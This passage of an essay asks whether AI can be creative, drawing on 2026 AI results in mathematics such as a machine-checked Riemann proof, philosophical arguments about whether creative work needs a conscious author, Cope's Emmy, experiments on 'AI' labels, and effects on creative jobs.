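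The history of imaginary numbers makes the task look less hopeless than his wording suggests. Sixteenth-century mathematicians had a formula for solving cubic equations. Applying it to x³ = 15x + 4 requires the square root of −121, even though the equation has an ordinary solution, x = 4, since 64 = 60 + 4. In 1572 Rafael Bombelli showed that if you calculate with these supposedly impossible roots as though they were numbers, they cancel out and leave 4. The rule against such roots was therefore blocking a method that otherwise worked. A machine given only the rule would have no reason to drop it, but one also given the cubic formula would have the same reason Bombelli had, though it would still have to recognize that reason and act on it.

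A fellow number theorist who reviewed du Sautoy's book recommended it, but thought the engineers had achieved very little in mathematics. Du Sautoy had asked Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, whether an algorithm could one day be elected to the Royal Society for proving a theorem. Hassabis whispered that they were already working on it. The reviewer called this promise hollow, and du Sautoy was unimpressed by the theorems he saw, which he compared to Muzak. That was a fair judgment of machine mathematics at the time, but it is now badly out of date.

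### The argument against language models

Today's sceptics base their case less on the program and more on the training data. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026), by Giorgio Franceschelli and Mirco Musolesi, accepts that systems built on language models already produce new, surprising and valuable results. It distinguishes three ways of going beyond examples. If the examples are points on a line, interpolation finds new points between them, extrapolation finds points further along the line, and "hyperpolation" finds points off it. Franceschelli and Musolesi think that transformation needs hyperpolation and that language models can't yet do it.

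They argue that letting a system write its own software tools would not take it beyond what its developers gave it. In their view, a language model also writes the tools by predicting likely text, so the tools fill gaps in the existing space and don't transform it. They apply the same reasoning to a formula in theoretical physics that GPT-5.2 derived by spotting a pattern in simpler expressions, and they count the derivation as extrapolation.

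Zahavy (2026), of Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* that generative AI has mastered finding patterns in data and is quickly mastering formal proof, but has no mechanism for inventing a new explanation. His example is general relativity, which Einstein developed when he had little data to work from.

Franceschelli and Musolesi's argument is weakest where it moves from "predicts likely text" to "stays within existing ideas". They allow an exception for models that further training has pushed away from human patterns. This exception is large, because developers now routinely train models by rewarding correct answers, much as AlphaGo's training rewarded wins. The argument is therefore about one way of training a model, and they mostly say "not yet". They say they would change their minds if, for example, an agent invented a new programming paradigm, artistic style or non-Euclidean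 geometry.

### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics is a good place to test this, because a proof is either right or wrong, and experts can judge whether its ideas are new.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to 377 open questions from nearly every branch of mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that a single unreleased model wrote all 722 papers, and that people edited only one of them. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The model solved about 9% of the roughly 4,000 problems it tried. Lean, a language for checking proofs by computer, had verified about half of the results, and the checks had found no mistakes by the model. In a handful of cases they found mistakes in the human literature, so the work overturned a few small beliefs.

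Mathematicians were divided about the value of the release. Jordan Ellenberg of the University of Wisconsin hoped people would find many uses for the new material once they had studied it. Terence Tao of UCLA worried that producing solutions in bulk leaves whole fields less fertile. Neither was reported as saying the model had introduced a new basic concept.

All 377 were questions that people had already asked. Boden described the same limitation in BACON, a family of programs dating from the 1970s. BACON did far easier work than OpenAI's model, rediscovering Kepler's third law and Ohm's law from old experimental data, and its programmers had told it to look for mathematical relationships. In Boden's view, the great breakthrough of early physics was to ask whether nature follows mathematical patterns at all. BACON only explored fields that the scientists it imitated had already transformed.

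There is some evidence of a model departing from its assigned question. Anthropic reports that Claude, when asked to resolve the Riemann hypothesis, at first failed but found a different new result in the process. But Anthropic describes that result as extending mathematicians' ideas.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis specifies where the zeta function equals zero, which controls how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Alpöge guided the work to a promising setting, and Claude outpaced him near the end. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, and according to *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), two independent checking programs accepted all of it.

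Most of the proof's tools were already known. *The architecture* lists Galois representations, bounds from a branch of number theory called Iwasawa theory, and theta lifts, which carry information from one family of highly symmetrical functions to another. The proof uses these tools in a striking way. To study primes up to a size x, it chains together about √x theta lifts, or about a thousand for primes up to a million. The chains replace an ingredient that was available in an older proof of a similar theorem but is missing for whole numbers.

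The Riemann hypothesis was true, as most mathematicians expected, but the proof overturned a belief about what proving it would take. According to Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Tao said in March 2026 that such a problem would probably need a new type of mathematics or a connection between previously unconnected areas. In October, Tao said the problem was beyond current AI and guessed that people and AI together might make further progress on it around 2050. The proof came five weeks later. Zador, who says he is not a mathematician, reports that it needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can yet tell. He compares Claude's approach to the brute-force search of the chess computer Deep Blue. Tao's other possibility, a new connection, looks closer to what happened, and in Boden's terms that would be combination on an enormous scale.

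Yates (2026) suggests in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that this may be mathematics' "Move 37" moment. The comparison is apt, but it helps the sceptic, because move 37 also followed the rules of Go, even though people weren't going to find it.

It is too early to be sure that the proof contains no new concept. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". An important new idea could be somewhere in those pages. The use of Lean doesn't rule this out, because Lean holds a proof to the accepted axioms but lets the author define new objects. The square root of minus one didn't contradict earlier mathematics either, and it became a new concept for the field when other mathematicians began to use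 it. If people extract a definition from Claude's proof and build on it, that will seriously weaken the claim that machines can't change the rules of a field.

### Models that don't know the future

Current models were trained on text that discusses the square root of minus one thousands of times, so testing whether they can invent it would be pointless. A fairer test would use a model trained only on text from before a discovery, and several groups have built such models. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. It could be tested on general relativity, Zahavy's example of a jump, which Einstein completed in 1915. *Introducing talkie* describes a larger model trained on 260 billion tokens from before 1931.

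Nobody appears to have tested du Sautoy's question on a model like this. His example would need a model trained on text from before the mid-sixteenth century, and far too little of that survives. General relativity would be a more practical test, but the present models are weak. On a set of hard multiple-choice school science questions, TypewriterLM got 28% right and talkie 36%, where guessing would get about 25%. A model at that level would almost certainly fail to find general relativity, so its failure would not be evidence about machines in general.

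Success would also be hard to interpret, because later knowledge can leak into models trained on old text. Old books carry modern library stamps and editors' notes, and developers often use modern models to teach the old-text models to answer questions. Luo and colleagues note that talkie could name who was US president in 1936, despite its earlier training cutoff.

Another approach is to disguise historical cases. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave an open model from 2025 pairs of rival explanations and asked which one was the reinterpretation, for example Einstein's relativity rather than Lorentz's aether. The model was right 87% of the time with the real names and 48% of the time, about chance, with the names replaced. It still scored 100% on relativity, because the formula is recognisable whatever the symbols are called. The model seems to have been remembering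 which side won, and choosing between two explanations should be much easier than inventing one. But the model was small, there were only five cases, and removing the names also removed what physicists at the time knew about the things the symbols stood for.

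## Whether creative work needs a conscious author

Suppose mathematicians do find a new concept in Claude's proof, or a generator starts a school of painting that people admire. Someone could still say that none of this is creative because nobody was behind it. As an argument, the claim about authorship goes like this:

1. Work is creative only if it expresses its maker's experience or intention.
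2. Machines have no experience and no intentions.
3. So nothing a machine makes is creative.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject one of them. The first adds a condition to Boden's definition, which requires only that creative work be new, surprising and valuable. The second describes present machines, but it would have to cover every machine anyone could build to show that creativity is permanently human. Blind tests of quality can't settle either premise, because they are designed to hide who or what made the work.

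### Jefferson's sonnet and Turing's exam

Geoffrey Jefferson, a professor of neurosurgery at Manchester, made the classic demand for a conscious author in a lecture to the Royal College of Surgeons on 9 June 1949, which Crosthwaite describes in *Clockwork Automata, Artificial Intelligence, and Why the Body of the Author Matters*. Jefferson said he would not agree that "machine equals brain" until a machine wrote a sonnet or a concerto because of emotions it felt, and knew that it had written it. He thought no mechanism could feel pleasure at its successes or grief when its valves fused, though merely signalling such feelings would be "an easy contrivance".

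Turing (1950) replied that, on this view, the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be that machine, and the same applies to other people. In practice we follow a "polite convention that everyone thinks". He suggested giving the sonnet-writing machine an oral exam. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and the machine says it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", and the machine says that would scan but nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day and Mr Pickwick wouldn't mind the comparison, the machine explains that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call a machine that gave such answers an easy contrivance. He expected most people on Jefferson's side to give up their argument rather than doubt that other people think.

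Machines can now handle questions like these, but many people still side with Jefferson. In *Human versus artificial creativity*, Holyoak (2025) gave GPT-5 one of his unpublished poems and found nothing to dispute in its analysis. He still thinks the model has no inner life, though he doesn't doubt that other people have one. These views are consistent because other people have brains and bodies like ours and a language model doesn't. A model has also learned from many human descriptions of joy and grief, so it would probably write about them whether or not it felt anything. Passing Turing's exam is therefore weak evidence that a machine feels, even though it is good evidence that the machine can discuss poetry.

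### What an author is supposed to supply

Holyoak, a cognitive psychologist at UCLA who also publishes poetry, thinks machines lack consciousness and emotion. His case study is his poem "The Sifter", which compares an old person's search through memory with a search for valuables in a burned house. A line in a television version of *The Leopard* gave him the idea, and he finished the poem three and a half months later. It drew on the fire that destroyed his family's house, his newborn son's first stare, and sea grass he had watched swaying off a Swedish island. GPT-5 wrote a poem from the same line in well under a minute. Two poets compared the poems without knowing which was which. Both identified the AI's, and one found it "pretty unoriginal and bland".

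Two poems, one of them by the experimenter, can't show much about quality. But Holyoak accepts that a suitably trained model could perhaps have written "The Sifter". He says the model's poem still wouldn't be authentic, because a model has no self to express. He compares a shoe with a footprint. Anything that protects a foot in the right way is a shoe, but a mark that looks exactly like a footprint is fake unless a foot made it. If artworks are like footprints, AI art will always be fake.

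Calling art a footprint restates the first premise without supporting it. Holyoak himself thinks some creative work is more like a shoe, since we would welcome a cure for cancer whoever or whatever found it. His poem is also an awkward example, because his experience didn't supply one of its most striking images, "last year's first snowflake", which stands for something beautiful that can't be recovered. He found "flake" in a rhyming dictionary, and it never snows where he lives. His experience may still have helped him see that the image suited a poem about loss. Blind tests of a machine's output can help to show whether a machine without experience could choose as well.

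Zappulli supports his case for a living body with a story from the *Zhuangzi* about Huizi, who receives a gourd weighing more than a hundred pounds and destroys it because it is too heavy to use as a water container and too big to make into a ladle. Zhuangzi asks why he didn't turn it into a vessel and float on the rivers and lakes. Zappulli takes the story to show that the world doesn't determine how we see it, much as people can see different things in the same inkblot. He thinks finding a new way of seeing depends on perception, whereas language models only put together tokens they already have.

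The story doesn't obviously support Zappulli, because Zhuangzi never sees the gourd. Huizi has already destroyed it, so Zhuangzi solves the problem from a verbal description, as a language model would have to. Zappulli could answer that Zhuangzi had seen other gourds and knew rivers at first hand. A robot with cameras could also learn about gourds and rivers at first hand, though it wouldn't be alive. Boden agreed that computers aren't alive, because they don't metabolise. But anyone who thinks this rules out creativity has to explain why metabolism matters for having ideas.

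The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argues that art comes from making choices. In *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art* (2024), he estimates that a ten-thousand-word story takes about ten thousand choices and a hundred-word prompt about a hundred. The program has to fill in the rest, either by averaging what other writers have done, which is bland, or by imitating one writer, which is derivative. Chiang accepts that someone who made enough choices through a generator could be an artist. For example, the film director Bennett Miller generated more than 100,000 images with DALL-E 2 to get the twenty he exhibited at the Gagosian gallery.

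Within a week, Wong (2024) replied in *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Art* that celebrated artists have often left choices to chance. One Dadaist dropped strips of paper and pasted them where they landed, and Salvador Dalí fired ink-filled bullets at lithographic stones. Counting choices doesn't separate prompting from chance-based art. Chiang could say that these artists chose the procedure and decided which results to keep, but someone who writes a prompt and picks one image out of fifty does the same.

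Counting the user's choices also measures only how much credit the user deserves. To deny the program credit, Chiang needs a separate argument. He argues that ChatGPT "feels nothing and desires nothing" and so has no intention to communicate, which is close to Holyoak's position. This argument is about current programs, since he thinks computers might one day do anything a person can, though not within a few years. In *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art* (2025), from Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities, he still found it hard to imagine AI helping writers do good work, except in the niche of using language models to write about language models.

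The philosopher Sean Kelly argues that creativity depends partly on how a community receives the work. In MIT Technology Review's *A philosopher argues that an AI can’t be an artist* (2019), he accepts that a program could change its own rules and produce music as strange to us as Arnold Schoenberg's was in 1913. In his view, Schoenberg was creative because people could find a vision of what the world should be in his music. Kelly says it would be a mistake to find such a vision in a program's output, because an algorithm is not a moral agent. He adds that we wouldn't call a monkey a great playwright if it happened to type *Othello*.

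Kelly admits that his claim "is not absolute". He says people may come to regard machines as creative, but that if they do, "we will have denigrated ourselves". This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a community's acceptance decides what is creative, because a community could then accept a machine. If accepting one would be a mistake, the community doesn't decide, and Kelly is relying on the premise that machines have nothing to express.

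Kelly also imagined an AI resolving a major open problem in mathematics. If experts could follow the proof, he wrote in MIT Technology Review, the machine might count as a creative mathematician, though not one far beyond us. If they couldn't, he argued, it wouldn't be a proof, because proving something means proving it to someone. The 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't fit this well, since computers have verified it but it is far too long for people to read. Mathematicians can be certain of a result before they understand the argument for it. Kelly warned that accepting such proofs would reduce mathematics to "a single bit of information: yes or no". That worry is reasonable, but it is separate from whether they are proofs.

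### Du Sautoy and Boden on future machines

Du Sautoy accepts something like the first premise, but thinks the second may one day be false. He told New Humanist (2019) that creativity, in the sense of a need to express an inner world, will not appear in a machine "until there is intention and an inner world". In the same interview, he said he saw no reason why machines could not one day become conscious.

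He uses "creative" in two senses. By Boden's three tests, AlphaGo's move 37 was creative, although AlphaGo had nothing to express. In the other sense, which he takes from the psychologist Carl Rogers, no machine is creative yet. He told the Goethe-Institut that consciousness is "nothing magical" and that in a machine it would arrive suddenly, like water turning to steam. He thought a machine's creativity would be the key to telling when it had become conscious. But this test has the same weakness as Turing's exam, because a generator trained on human poems and diaries can write movingly about an inner life whether or not it has one.

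Boden thought nobody could yet say whether a computer could "really" be creative. The answer depends on disputes about meaning and consciousness, and also on whether people could ever accept a computer as part of their moral community. She saw no conclusive argument on either side, and told even her youngest readers not to expect a definitive answer in their lifetimes. The difficulty also applies to people. As she noted, many philosophers think that no natural science, not even neuroscience, can explain the abilities of human minds.

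*Creativity and AI*, a 2023 reply to Boden, argues that she had already defined creativity in a way that existing AI systems satisfy. According to the reply, she then built in a human standard by making "real" creativity depend on autonomy, intentionality, valuation, emotion and consciousness. This objection has some merit, since people call a theorem creative without checking what the mathematician felt. But emotion and consciousness aren't uniquely human, because dogs presumably have both. Requiring them reserves creativity for living things only if no machine could have them, and in 2009 Boden left open whether one could.

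### Emmy's mazurkas

Long before today's AI generators, listeners had to decide how much an author matters. David Cope, a professor of music at the University of California, Santa Cruz, wrote Experiments in Musical Intelligence, a program known as EMI or Emmy. It used a database of features typical of particular composers to write new pieces in the styles of Bach, Beethoven, Chopin, Mahler and Scott Joplin.

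The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had thought such music was beyond a program. In *Sounds Like Bach*, he recalls calling a similar idea a "shameful misestimation of the depth of the human spirit". In 1995 he found an Emmy mazurka in the style of Chopin in one of Cope's books. He explains in *The Surprising Prowess of an Automated Music Composer* that he had played Chopin's 50 or 60 mazurkas dozens of times and was sure nobody could fool him. But Boden reports that playing Emmy's mazurkas forced him to change his mind about what a program could produce. He was much less sure what this meant, and wrote in *Sounds Like Bach* that he had no clear resolution after years of grappling with the question.

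Emmy's music could fool experts too. A blog post, *sounds like bach* (2009), quotes Hofstadter's account of a lecture at the Eastman School of Music that included one mazurka by Chopin and one by Emmy. Nearly all the composition and music-theory teachers took Emmy's for the real Chopin. One pair of pieces is weak evidence of Emmy's usual standard, but listeners with this much training are hard to fool.

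Many people who knew where the music came from dismissed it, and some refused to listen. Boden adds that even those who admired Emmy's scores tended to value them less because they regarded them as computer output, which could go on forever. In 2005 Cope destroyed the database he had taken 25 years to build, which made Emmy's output finite, like any human composer's.

If destroying the database made the music more valuable, the music had been worth less partly because it wasn't scarce. Chiang makes a similar point in an interview with TU Dresden. He imagines a machine that makes a new, profoundly moving image at every press of a button, and suggests that nobody could react with rapture to all of them. He's probably right, but the same would be true of a human painter who worked that fast. Another objection to Emmy is that any feeling in its mazurkas is Chopin's, taken from his scores. That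 seems stronger, although it applies equally to a person who imitates Chopin.

### What an "AI" label changes

Experiments can separate the effect of a work's origin from the effect of its quality. In 2023, Lucas Bellaiche, Paul Seli and colleagues showed people AI-generated paintings, each randomly labelled "human-created" or "AI-created". People liked the paintings labelled "human-created" more, and rated them more beautiful, more profound and worth more. Since the labels were random, the paintings themselves can't explain the difference.

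In *Ethics in Creative Production with a Focus on the (Italian) Public’s Perceptions*, Micalizzi combined experiments and interviews with a survey of a representative sample of Italians. People often found AI-generated sounds and images technically proficient and aesthetically convincing, but rarely saw them as fully creative or as the work of an author. But Holyoak notes that readers tend to assume a person wrote the poems they like, so non-experts often attribute AI poems to people.

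These results show that people care who made something, but they don't show whether people should care. In some cases, such as a child's fan letter, they clearly should. During the 2024 Olympics, Google withdrew a commercial in which a father used its Gemini model to write his daughter's fan letter to an athlete. Chiang says that such a letter matters because it is heartfelt, and that nobody expects it to be extraordinary. The first premise of the claim about authorship is close to right for a fan letter, but much less plausible for a supermarket jingle.

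### Paid work without an author

A company that needs music for a corporate video may not care whether the composer felt anything. So even if creative work does need a conscious author, that gives working artists little protection, and Frey and Osborne's job forecasts didn't depend on it. Du Sautoy told the Goethe-Institut that jobs writing music for corporate videos and programming simple games would disappear. Holyoak worries that AI songs, advertising copy and scripts may be "good enough" for most audiences, and they are cheap.

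Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou found some evidence of lost work among freelancers on a large online platform after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Those in the writing-related occupations most exposed to it got about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less. Image generators had similar effects on freelancers in visual work, and a strong record gave no clear protection. The study measured the early effects of models much weaker than today's, and it covered short freelance jobs rather than careers in publishing or film. Better models could replace more of this work, though lower prices might also increase demand for it.

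Sales and valuations are harder to interpret. MIT Technology Review reports that *Portrait of Edmond Belamy*, an image the Paris collective Obvious made with AI in 2018, sold for $432,500. But Obvious signed it with part of the algorithm's formula instead of an artist's name, and the novelty probably raised the price. The introduction to Zappulli's 2026 article values China's AI film industry at $3 billion and the American music-generation company Suno at $5.4 billion. These valuations reflect what investors expect, not how much income musicians and film crews have lost.

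### The value of making things

Some writers in 2026 defended human creative work without claiming that machines can't do it. Bhattacharya's *AI is revolutionising mathematics* begins with Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur who used ChatGPT to solve a 60-year-old problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bhattacharya finds this exciting, but says a good proof also explains why something is true. People still read Euclid for understanding, not because they doubt the theorems. He says part of the value of art and literature likewise lies in the years of apprenticeship and the struggle to say something true, and that this would hold even if machines wrote novels that fooled critics.

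In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis (2026) describes a theorem from his own career that was easy to prove once he had the right definitions. The hard part was sensing that such a theorem should exist and finding a way to express it. His definitions later appeared in a 700-page book. He announced another theorem on a conference slide but never wrote out the proof, and he thinks that claiming the result removed anyone else's incentive to do so. Bhattacharya fears that AI will have this effect on a much larger scale, because mathematicians get little credit for finding a clearer route to a known result.

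Amit Zoran, a computer scientist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, makes a related argument about art. He argues that people once had to spend years learning to see or listen before they could make sophisticated work, and that this learning changed them. Now they can produce such work with AI without being changed in this way, which Zoran calls "decoupling". His argument starts from the fact that AI can make sophisticated work, although the title of Neuroscience News' *Why AI Cannot Replace the Transformative Power of Human Creativity* (2026) could suggest a technical limit.

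Learning the cello changes the learner however well a program can play, and it would do so even if the program were conscious. Such benefits give people a reason to keep making things, but they don't stop machines from making them too. People kept playing chess after the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. But a composer may gain a great deal from years of practice without giving anyone else a reason to pay for the work. A company that needs music for a corporate video only wants the music.
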